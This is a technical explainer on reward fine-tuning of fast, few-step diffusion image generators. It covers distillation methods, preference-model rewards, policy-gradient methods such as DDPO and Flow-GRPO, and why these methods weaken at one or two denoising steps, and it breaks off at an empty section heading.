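# Reward fine-tuning of fast image generators with non-differentiable rewards and learned surrogates

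## Fast image generators and the rewards used to train them

A fast image generator is a diffusion model that produces a picture from a text prompt in one to four runs of its neural network, while an ordinary diffusion model needs twenty or more. Developers make fast generators by distillation, in which they train a fast "student" model to reproduce what a slow "teacher" model generates. Many then add reward fine-tuning, in which a scoring rule (the reward) rates the generator's pictures and training shifts the generator towards pictures with higher scores. The reward may be a network that predicts which of two pictures people would prefer, or a program that checks the spelling on a generated shop sign.

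*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) reports that the 20-step version of its model takes 3.15 seconds to generate a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels on a single Nvidia H100 processor, while the distilled 4-step version takes 0.84 seconds. Generation speed also affects the resources needed for reward fine-tuning, because most methods generate new pictures in every round of training. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a many-step model, this generation typically takes up most of the time and memory.

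### From noise to picture

To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images and train a network to undo the damage. If $x_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same size, the noisy version at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). In flow-matching diffusion models, $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, so image and noise have equal weight at $t = 0.5$. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the text prompt $c$, and predicts the noise, the clean image, or the "velocity" $v = \epsilon - x_0$, which is the direction from image to noise. Except at the extreme noise levels, simple arithmetic converts any one of these predictions into the other two. The training loss, usually called the denoising loss, is the squared error of the prediction.

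Most current models work on a latent, a compressed version of the image. An encoder network turns the image into this smaller array of numbers, the diffusion model works only on such arrays, and a decoder network turns the finished array into pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers. In the formulas that follow, $x$ stands for the latent where the model uses one. Rewards usually take the decoded image as input, so the latent must be decoded before it can be scored.

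Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler draws pure noise at level 1 and moves it down to level 0 in denoising steps, each of which calls the network once and follows the predicted velocity for a short distance, from level $t$ to a lower level $s$:

$$x_s = x_t - (t-s)\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

The path from noise to image generally curves, and the predicted velocity is right only at the point where the network computed it. A long straight step therefore leaves the path.

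This problem is worst when a single step goes all the way from level 1 to level 0. A network trained on squared error predicts an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy input. At level 1 the input contains no trace of any image, so the prediction for "a dog on a beach" is the average of all pictures that fit those words, which is a blur. The single step lands exactly on that blur, whatever the starting noise. A short step towards the blur does little harm, because the input then contains a faint hint of one layout and the next prediction averages over a narrower set of images.

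The first modern diffusion models took 1,000 steps to generate an image. Better numerical solvers cut this to tens, but quality falls visibly when standard samplers use fewer than ten (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*). *Latent Consistency Models* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2023) measured the decline using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for which lower is better. Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DDIM, a standard solver, scored 13.8 at eight steps, 22.4 at four, 81 at two and 183 at one.

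The number of network calls can be twice the number of steps, because most models use classifier-free guidance. This runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two outputs so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Distillation usually also builds the effect of guidance into the model, which removes the need for the second call.

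### How distillation cuts the steps

**Consistency distillation** trains a function $f_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ to map any point on one of the teacher's paths directly to the clean end of that path. Each training step adds noise to a real image, uses the teacher to move one step down the path, and has the student predict the endpoint from the points before and after that move. The loss is the distance between the two predictions. Only the prediction from the noisier point receives a gradient; the other comes from a slowly updated copy of the student and serves as the target. At zero noise the function must return its input unchanged, so its output there is correct, and training extends this correctness to progressively higher noise levels. Luo and colleagues applied the method to latents and called the result a latent consistency model (LCM). They compared noise levels 20 apart because neighbouring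 levels in Stable Diffusion's schedule of 1,000 are so similar that the student learns very little from comparing them. Their LCM reached an FID of 35.4 in one step, 13.3 in two and 11.1 in four. Training a version for two to four steps took as little as 32 hours on one A100 processor.

**Adversarial distillation** adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the student learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A blurred average is easy to detect, so this training favours sharp pictures even in a single step. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method behind SDXL-Turbo, also trains the student to match a frozen teacher. Noise is added to the student's picture, the teacher denoises it, and the student's loss includes the distance between its picture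 and the teacher's version. In the paper's ablation, one-step FID was 20.8 with the discriminator alone, 315.6 with the teacher alone and 20.6 with both, which suggests that the low FID is mostly due to the discriminator. The teacher more clearly improves how well pictures match their prompts. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), which describes a competing method, lists two drawbacks of SDXL-Turbo. Its discriminator works on pixels, which makes high resolutions computationally demanding, and the adversarial loss does not require the student to reproduce the full variety of the teacher's pictures.

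**Distribution matching distillation** (DMD) drops the requirement that the student reproduce the teacher's output for each individual noise sample. The student's pictures need only follow the same overall distribution as the teacher's. To measure the mismatch, the method keeps an auxiliary diffusion model, often called the "fake" model, and trains it continually on the student's own output. The trainer takes a student picture $\hat{x}_\theta$, adds noise to get $\tilde{x}_t$, and evaluates both networks there. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, the gradient of the student's loss is

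$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_t \,\big(v_{\text{teacher}}(\tilde{x}_t,t) - v_{\text{fake}}(\tilde{x}_t,t)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \hat{x}_\theta}{\partial \theta} \right],$$

with a positive weight $w_t$ that depends on the noise level. Where the two velocities agree, the student gets no push. Where they differ, the update moves its pictures towards regions that the teacher produces more often than the student does. The fake model has to keep pace with a changing student, and this makes the method costly. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) reports five updates of the fake model for each update of the student, and about 60 hours on 64 A100 processors to distil the SDXL model. Distribution matching is nevertheless a leading approach for few-step models. Work on it continues: *eDMD* (2026) trains the fake model only on the student's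 final pictures, on the ground that intermediate states distort the update, and reports better four-step results than earlier variants on recent models such as FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1.

**Average-velocity models** change what the network predicts. An ordinary flow-matching model gives the velocity at one point on the path. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) instead trains a network to give the average velocity over a whole interval, from level $t$ down to level $r$:

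$$u(x_t, t, r) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(x_s, s)\, ds .$$

Displacement equals average velocity multiplied by time, so a single jump using the average velocity $u$, $x_r = x_t - (t-r)\,u$, lands on the right point however much the path bends. Computing the integral that defines $u$ would be slow for every training example. Differentiating the definition removes the integral and gives $u = v - (t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$, which the trainer can evaluate at a single point, but the network then has to learn a more complicated function. *Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026) cuts the number of steps in large text-to-image models by a factor of up to 12, but has to correct a "mean-seeking bias" that appears when a model uses few steps to generate samples from a complex distribution.

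Developers often combine these methods. Microsoft's 4-step version of Lens, for instance, uses distribution matching together with an adversarial loss.

### The two-step sampler

An LCM can produce a picture in one call, and a second call improves it considerably. The second call cannot simply continue from the first result, because that result is already at noise level 0. The sampler therefore adds noise again, up to an intermediate level $\tau$, and maps the outcome to a clean image once more:

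$$\hat{x}^{(1)} = f_\theta(\epsilon, 1, c), \qquad x_\tau = \alpha_\tau \hat{x}^{(1)} + \sigma_\tau \epsilon', \qquad \hat{x}^{(2)} = f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $\epsilon'$ is a new noise sample. The decoder turns $\hat{x}^{(2)}$ into the final image. The added noise hides the flawed detail of the first attempt but leaves a rough layout, so the second call has an easier problem than starting from pure noise. In the measurements above, the second call lowers FID from 35.4 to 13.3.

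For a fixed prompt and starting noise, $\epsilon'$ is the only source of chance. Once the sampler has drawn it, the second step is deterministic, so the same $x_\tau$ always gives the same picture. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a central obstacle to training such models by policy gradients, which rely on the probability of each random step. Models trained by distribution matching commonly predict and re-noise in the same way. Average-velocity models can also jump from level to level without fresh noise, in which case the starting noise determines the whole picture.

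### Preference models

The most common rewards for image generators are preference models, networks that take a prompt and a picture and return a single number. They are trained on comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two pictures than to rate pictures consistently. For ImageReward (2023), annotators ranked several pictures generated from the same prompt. For PickScore (2023), users of a public web application typed their own prompts and chose between two results. HPSv3 (2025) uses more than a million comparisons, and its pictures include real photographs. Each model starts from a network that already relates images to text. ImageReward starts from BLIP, PickScore from CLIP, and HPSv3 from a larger general-purpose vision-language model.

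The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If the network gives scores $r(c, x^w)$ and $r(c, x^l)$ to two pictures for the same prompt, the model puts the probability that a person prefers $x^w$ at

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,x^w)}}{e^{r(c,x^w)} + e^{r(c,x^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} .$$

Suppose the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted probability that an annotator chooses the higher-scoring picture is about 73%. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choice the annotator made. If the annotator chose the higher-scoring picture, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move slightly further apart. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is almost three times as strong. The three preference models use variants of this loss.

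The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so a score has no meaning in isolation, and comparing scores across prompts is risky. The formula also assumes that one number per picture can account for everyone's choices. But annotators disagree, and the network learns something closer to the average taste of a particular group looking at the kinds of pictures in the training set. Its scores may be poor guides for very different kinds of pictures.

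A preference model is a neural network with a continuous output, so it is a differentiable reward. Its reward gradient is the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the score fastest. A trainer who has access to the model's weights can compute this gradient and pass it back through the decoder into the generator.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

Many of the qualities that users care about come as a score and nothing more. The gradient can be missing for quite different reasons.

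Some rewards depend on a discrete output. To test whether a generated sign reads "OPEN", a text-recognition program reads the picture and the reward counts correct letters. If the program reads "OPFN", the score is 0.75. Darkening one pixel slightly almost never changes the reading, so the score stays at 0.75 and its slope is zero. At some point a further change makes the program read "OPEN" and the score jumps to 1. The trainer can't work out which way to alter the picture from either the flat stretch or the jump. Object counts and yes/no answers to questions such as "is the cup to the left of the plate?" behave in the same way. GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that also serves as a training reward, uses object detectors and classifiers to check counts, colours and positions. Jia and colleagues give another example, a score for how poorly a picture compresses, which depends on file size.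 Some of these rewards have a smooth substitute. A trainer with access to the weights of a question-answering model can use the probability it assigns to "yes" in place of the printed word.

Other rewards involve random choices. For example, a captioning model may describe the generated picture, and a language model then compares the description with the prompt. The captioner picks its words one at a time, often at random, and each pick breaks the chain of derivatives from the score to the pixels. The same picture can also receive different scores on different runs, which adds noise that training has to average out.

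Human votes provide no gradient. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists people's binary likes among the signals that gradient-based methods exclude. A click records that someone liked a picture but not what would have made it better, and collecting each vote takes time or money. One way to address this is to train a preference model on past votes, but that model inherits the weaknesses described above.

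The last case is a judge whose gradient exists in principle but can't be obtained in practice. To fine-tune Lens, the Microsoft team used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model available through an online interface that returned no gradients. For each prompt, a related model wrote ten specific criteria, the team added a general one on physical plausibility, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the pictures against the list. Each of the 180 training steps used 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, for a total of about 207,000 scored pictures. Having the judge's weights does not always solve the problem, because computing a gradient requires storing the intermediate results of the whole network. For a judge with many billions of parameters, this can exceed the memory left after loading the generator.

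A smooth substitute or a larger computer may make it possible to get a gradient from a question-answering model, but not from a user's click. Methods that use only scores work with every type of reward, but they don't use the extra information from a gradient when one is available.

### The optimisation problem

Whatever the reward, the aim of fine-tuning has the same form. Write $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the distribution of pictures that the generator produces for prompt $c$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the original model. Luo, Hu and colleagues state the general objective as

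$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(x, c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average target reward, and the right-hand term penalises moving away from the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the generator's own pictures. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows quickly as the generator makes more pictures that the original would hardly ever make. Without a penalty or some other limit, the generator can drift towards pictures that exploit flaws in the reward, which is called over-optimisation.

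The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily fine-tuning penalizes change from the original model relative to reward. A generator flexible enough to reach the exact optimum would have the distribution $p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$. If the original model produces two pictures equally often and one scores a point higher, the optimum produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. With a small enough $\beta$, the optimum therefore almost always favors the higher-scoring picture, even when the difference in score is minor or comes from an error in the score.

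The penalty is hard to compute directly for few-step generators because they do not provide the probability of a finished image. One way to estimate its gradient is to compare the teacher and fake networks on noised samples, as in distribution matching.

For the reward term, the chain rule gives the effect of the generator's weights on the score of one picture:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta, c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x\, r(x_\theta, c).$$

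Backpropagation through the generator gives the factor $\partial x_\theta / \partial \theta$ and takes little compute for one or two steps. When the reward is non-differentiable, $\nabla_x r$ is unknown. Policy gradients avoid it by using reward scores and sample probabilities, while surrogate rewards replace it with the gradient of a trained network.

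## Learning from a score alone with many denoising steps

A policy gradient uses the probability of each sample, but a diffusion model does not provide the probability of a finished image, because that is a sum over all the noisy paths that can end at the image. Two teams avoided this sum by working with the individual denoising steps, whose probabilities are easy to compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). At almost the same time, *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) combined the idea with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

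### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward scores the outcome. DDPO applies this scheme to the sequence of latents $x_K, x_{K-1}, \dots, x_0$ in image generation, where $x_K$ is pure noise and $x_0$ is the finished latent. The state at step $k$ consists of the prompt $c$, the step number and the current latent $x_k$. The action is the next latent, $x_{k-1}$. The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step and zero after every other step.

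The policy is the sampler itself, in a version that adds some noise at every step:

$$x_{k-1} = \mu_\theta(x_k, k, c) + \sigma_k \epsilon_k .$$

The network determines the mean $\mu_\theta$, while the noise size $\sigma_k$ follows a preset schedule that training leaves alone. Each step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and the logarithm of its probability density is, apart from a constant,

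$$\log p_\theta(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c) = -\frac{\|x_{k-1} - \mu_\theta(x_k,k,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} .$$

### The score-function gradient

The expected reward for a prompt is an average over all paths from noise to image, $J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:K} \mid c)\, r(x_0, c)\, dx_{0:K}$. Changing the weights $\theta$ changes only the probabilities of the paths, so the gradient acts on $p_\theta$ and leaves $r$ untouched. The identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$ then turns the integral back into an average that the trainer can estimate from samples. The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, and the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on the weights. The result is

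$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c) \right].$$

The update doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so $r$ can be a spelling check or a click. For a Gaussian step, each term in the sum is the scaled noise $\epsilon_k / \sigma_k$, backpropagated through the network from its output $\mu_\theta$. So the update moves each step's mean in the direction of the noise sampled at that step, in proportion to the final image's score.

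If all scores are positive, this formula reinforces every picture, some more than others. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the mean score for the prompt, so that the steps that produced below-average pictures become less likely. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla \log p$ averages to zero. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. Fan and colleagues also tried a value network, which predicts the final reward from the noisy latent $x_k$ and serves as a baseline for that step. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", the value network raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

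### Reusing pictures, with clipping

The formula holds only for pictures from the current weights. After one update, the trainer would have to discard the whole batch and generate a new one. To get several updates from a batch, both teams weight each step by an importance ratio, which compares its probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated it:

$$\rho_k = \frac{p_\theta(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c)} .$$

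The correction becomes unreliable when the two sets of weights differ a lot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, deals with this by clipping the ratio. With $A$ for the reward minus its baseline, the trainer maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_k A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_k,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\, A\big).$$

The gradient becomes zero once the new weights make the step more than $1+\delta$ times as probable as before for a good picture ($A > 0$), or less than $1-\delta$ times as probable for a bad one. Black and colleagues needed a very narrow range, $\delta = 0.0001$, and Fan and colleagues used the same value.

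### The penalty in DPOK

The KL penalty on finished pictures is as hard to compute as their probabilities. Fan and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the sum of the divergences of the separate steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(x_{k-1} \mid x_k, c)\big)\Big].$$

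The bound holds because each path includes the final picture, so two models' paths must differ at least as much as their pictures do. Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same variance, so it equals the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_k^2$.

In a test on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it kept both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score high. Most DPOK experiments trained a new model for each prompt. In a larger run on 183 prompts, average ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score stayed about the same.

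### DDPO's experiments

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four tasks, using 50 denoising steps and 256 images per round of training. Two tasks were based on the size of the compressed image file, with one rewarding smaller files and the other larger ones. The third used a network that predicts aesthetic ratings. In the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The file-size tasks are a clean test because internet captions rarely mention file size and users can't request it in a prompt.

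The comparison method was reward-weighted regression, which applies the ordinary denoising loss to generated pictures and gives high-scoring ones more weight. On the file-size and aesthetic tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than this method with the same number of scored pictures. Generating and scoring 50,000 pictures took about four hours on a large cluster of Google TPUs. The effects of fine-tuning carried over to animals outside the training prompts and, to some extent, to household objects.

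Prompts in the fourth task had the form "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never succeeded on some of them, and Black and colleagues note that such a prompt would be unlikely to improve if trained alone, because every picture would fail. These prompts improved only because the model succeeded on other prompts in the same run. DDPO had no KL penalty, and the team hand-picked the last checkpoint before the pictures deteriorated.

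### Making a flow model random

Flow-matching models later became the dominant type of image generator, and they posed a new problem for policy gradients. Their usual sampler is deterministic: once it has drawn the starting noise, every later step follows from it, and there is no step probability to adjust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding randomness in a way that leaves the distribution of latents at every noise level unchanged. In place of the plain step from level $t$ to level $s$, their sampler computes

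$$x_s = x_t - (t-s)\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t \sqrt{t-s}\;\epsilon .$$

The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$, since substituting $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and $v = \epsilon - x_0$ gives $\epsilon$. So the extra term removes some of the old noise, and the last term adds fresh noise. For short steps the two amounts balance, and the latent arrives at level $s$ with the right total amount of noise.

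The noise schedule is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, and Liu and colleagues chose $a = 0.7$. With this value, the fresh noise added in a step from level 0.5 to level 0.4 has a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.4 for all the noise in the image after the step. With $a = 0.1$, the pictures varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Values well above 0.7 damaged the pictures so badly that the reward dropped to zero.

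Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so the importance ratio, the clipping and the step-by-step KL penalty carry over from the earlier methods. The team generated training pictures in 10 steps and kept the usual 40 for final use, which made training more than four times as fast. The 10-step pictures have drifting colours and blurred detail, but training depends only on which pictures are better than the others.

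Training uses the random sampler, but users normally run the finished model with the deterministic one. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested DDPO with both and found that most of the gain remained after this switch. Training at the standard noise level raised ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.92 with the random sampler and to 0.84 with the deterministic one. Training with 1.2 times the standard noise raised it to 1.03 and 0.92, but 1.5 times gave lower scores than 1.2 times.

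### The group advantage

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, comes from the training of language models. Its purpose is to avoid the value network, a second model that takes up memory and needs training of its own. For each prompt the generator produces a group of $G$ pictures, and each picture's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} .$$

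Suppose four pictures of a sign that should read "OPEN" score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every step that led to the first picture more probable and every step that led to the last one less probable, while the middle two have no effect. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that their training batches contain 48 groups, or 1,152 pictures.

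Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, which is not always desirable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example of two groups, one with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get the same advantages, although the differences in the second may be only noise in the reward model. Their method drops the division within each prompt, raises the size of each difference to a power above 1 so that small gaps count for less, and rescales by the spread of the whole batch. After training on preference and text-matching scores, FLUX.1 Dev reached 0.67 on GenEval, which was not part of the reward. A close relative of Flow-GRPO that uses the usual advantage reached 0.54.

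A group whose pictures all get the same score provides no training signal. If a fraction $p$ of the pictures for a prompt succeed, the chance that a group of $G$ pictures contains no success is $(1-p)^G$. For $G = 24$, this chance is about 1.5% when $p = 0.16$ but 62% when $p = 0.02$. Partial credit reduces this problem. The text reward, for example, falls gradually with the number of wrong letters.

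### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for each of three rewards, with and without the KL penalty. The image-quality columns give DeQA scores, from a separate model that rates distortions and damaged texture. The original model scores 4.07.

| Training reward | Before | After, with KL | After, without KL | Quality, with KL | Quality, without KL |
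|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The penalty barely lowers the target reward, though training takes longer. On the first two tasks, it prevents a clear loss of quality. For PickScore, it keeps the pictures varied; without it, different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures in one style. Within GenEval, the largest gain was in positioning objects according to the prompt, where the score rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The overall score still rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds of object absent from the training prompts.

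Later methods mostly reach similar scores with less training. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attributes some of the waste in the plain method to giving every step equal credit for a reward that arrives only at the end. TempFlow-GRPO changes how much credit each step receives, while *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) also distributes credit across the picture. In that paper's comparison, Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 on GenEval after 4,800 training steps, TempFlow-GRPO 0.94 after 3,000 and ReSC-Flow-GRPO 0.95 after 1,800. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, which depend on the set-up. Liu and colleagues themselves reached 0.95 with Flow-GRPO.

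A rise from 0.63 to 0.95 could mean that the model has learned new abilities or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. To find out which, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 32 pictures per prompt with both the original model and the public Flow-GRPO version. For single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours, the original model already got almost every prompt right at least once in 32 tries. One picture from the fine-tuned model was as good as the best of 4 to 10 from the original.

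Results were different for spatial relations, where the original model succeeded in 16% of pictures and failed in all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 prompts. The fine-tuned model got those 31 right 93% of the time. Even 128 tries with the original model did not match one try with the fine-tuned model. Zhang and Liu's explanation resembles the one for DDPO's dolphins. They suggest that the original model makes little use of words such as "left of" in any prompt, so training on successes from some prompts corrects a fault that affects them all. Their small training runs fit this account, since prompts that had always failed improved little over the first 26,000 pictures and showed clear gains only later. The evidence covers one base model, and the object detector that supplied the training reward also judged the results. Fine-tuning also made pictures for the same prompt a third less varied by a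 standard measure.

### Why a bare score is a weak signal

A simple case shows how much information a policy gradient has to do without. Let the policy draw $d$ numbers, $x_i = \mu_i + \epsilon_i$, where each $\epsilon_i$ is independent noise with standard deviation 1. The reward is the sum of all the numbers, so its slope is 1 in each of them. After subtraction of the mean reward, what remains is $\sum_j \epsilon_j$, and the score-function estimate of the slope for number $i$ from one sample is

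$$g_i = \epsilon_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} \epsilon_j .$$

This is correct on average. The product $\epsilon_i \epsilon_i$ averages 1 and the products with the other noises average 0, so the mean of $g_i$ is 1. The mean of $g_i^2$ is $3 + (d-1) = d+2$, where the 3 is the mean of $\epsilon_i^4$ and each of the other $d-1$ numbers contributes 1. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of $d+1$. The variance grows with $d$ because the single score mixes the effects of all the numbers, so the others act as noise when estimating the effect of any one.

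For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, SDXL uses a latent of 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 numbers. The estimate of a slope whose true value is 1 then has a standard deviation of about 256. If the reward has a gradient, that gradient gives all 65,536 slopes exactly from one picture.

Averaging over $N$ pictures divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. It falls to about 52 with a group of 24 and to about 7.5 with 1,152 pictures. Reducing it to 1 would take about 65,000 pictures per update. If the mean reward were ten times the spread between pictures and the trainer did not subtract it as a baseline, the variance would be about 100 times as large.

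These figures would make the method hopeless if every number in the latent had its own adjustable weight, but in a real generator each weight affects many numbers at once. At the opposite extreme, a single weight shifts all $d$ numbers together. Its slope is $d$, the estimate is $\big(\sum_j \epsilon_j\big)^2$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,d$, so the noise is only about 1.4 times the signal, however large the latent. Actual weights fall between these two cases, and a few hundred scores can give a usable signal for weights that affect layout or lettering across many pictures. Small, clipped updates over thousands of rounds average out much of the remaining error.

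In practice, having many denoising steps helps by making the random variation useful, although it does not reduce the variance in this linear example. Noise added early in the path can change where an object stands or which letters appear, and the remaining steps turn the result into a clean picture. The finished images therefore differ in ways the reward can measure. But Luo and colleagues point out in their paper on TDM-R1 that the final score is a one-sample estimate of how good an intermediate latent was, and that this estimate gets noisier the more randomness is still to come. Some later variants therefore make part of the path deterministic, or train on only one or two of its steps. A one- or two-step generator has too few steps for such choices.

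## Why policy gradients break down at one or two steps

Black and colleagues designed DDPO for a sampler that adds fresh noise dozens of times per image. A two-step generator adds fresh noise only once, between its two network calls, and a one-step generator never does. Jia and colleagues (CVPR 2025) give three reasons why policy gradients do badly in this setting. The last call has no probability to adjust, the sampler produces too little variety to learn from, and a small change in the second call's input can change the score drastically. These arguments differ in strength, and the one about variety needs the most correction.

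### The last call has no probability

For a given starting noise $\epsilon$, the re-noised latent $x_\tau$ of the two-step sampler is a Gaussian draw around $\alpha_\tau f_\theta(\epsilon, 1, c)$, so $\log p_\theta(x_\tau \mid \epsilon, c)$ has the same form as for a step in DDPO. The final latent, $\hat{x}^{(2)} = f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c)$, is a deterministic function of $x_\tau$. Its distribution given $x_\tau$ therefore puts all the probability on a single point and has no density to differentiate.

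The weights $\theta$ affect the expected reward $J$ through both calls, and the full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ r(\hat{x}^{(2)}, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_\tau \mid \epsilon, c) \Big] + \mathbb{E}\left[ \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x\, r(\hat{x}^{(2)}, c) \right].$$

The derivative in the right-hand term treats $x_\tau$ as fixed. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, derive the same split for any number of steps, and train with both terms when the reward is differentiable. If the reward is only a score, $\nabla_x r$ is missing and the trainer has to make do with the truncated gradient

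$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{trunc}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ r(\hat{x}^{(2)}, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_\tau \mid \epsilon, c) \Big].$$

The truncated gradient trains the first call to supply better inputs to the second call as it currently is, but contains no information about how the second call should change. Because both calls use the same weights, each update also alters the second call, in a direction that the gradient does not account for.

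A sampler that adds noise after every step except the last gets a training signal from 49 of 50 steps, 3 of 4, 1 of 2, or 0 of 1. For a one-step generator, the truncated gradient is therefore exactly zero, whatever the reward. The last step also changes the image more when there are fewer steps. In a 50-step sampler with even spacing, it only lowers the noise level from 0.02 to 0. In a two-step sampler, it starts at a noise level of about 0.5 and produces all the fine detail, including the exact shapes of letters.

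At four steps, leaving the last step out of the policy gradient seems to do little harm. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with differentiable rewards, so they could add the missing term and measure its effect. Policy-gradient updates for the first three steps, together with continued distillation, raised PickScore from 22.51 to 23.45. Adding the reward gradient through the last step raised it to 23.57 but did not improve HPSv2, another preference score. The continued distillation also trained the last step in these runs, which may have made up for part of the missing signal. Leaving out the last step can do more harm in a two-step generator, because that step does a much larger share of the generation.

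### Variety and the starting noise

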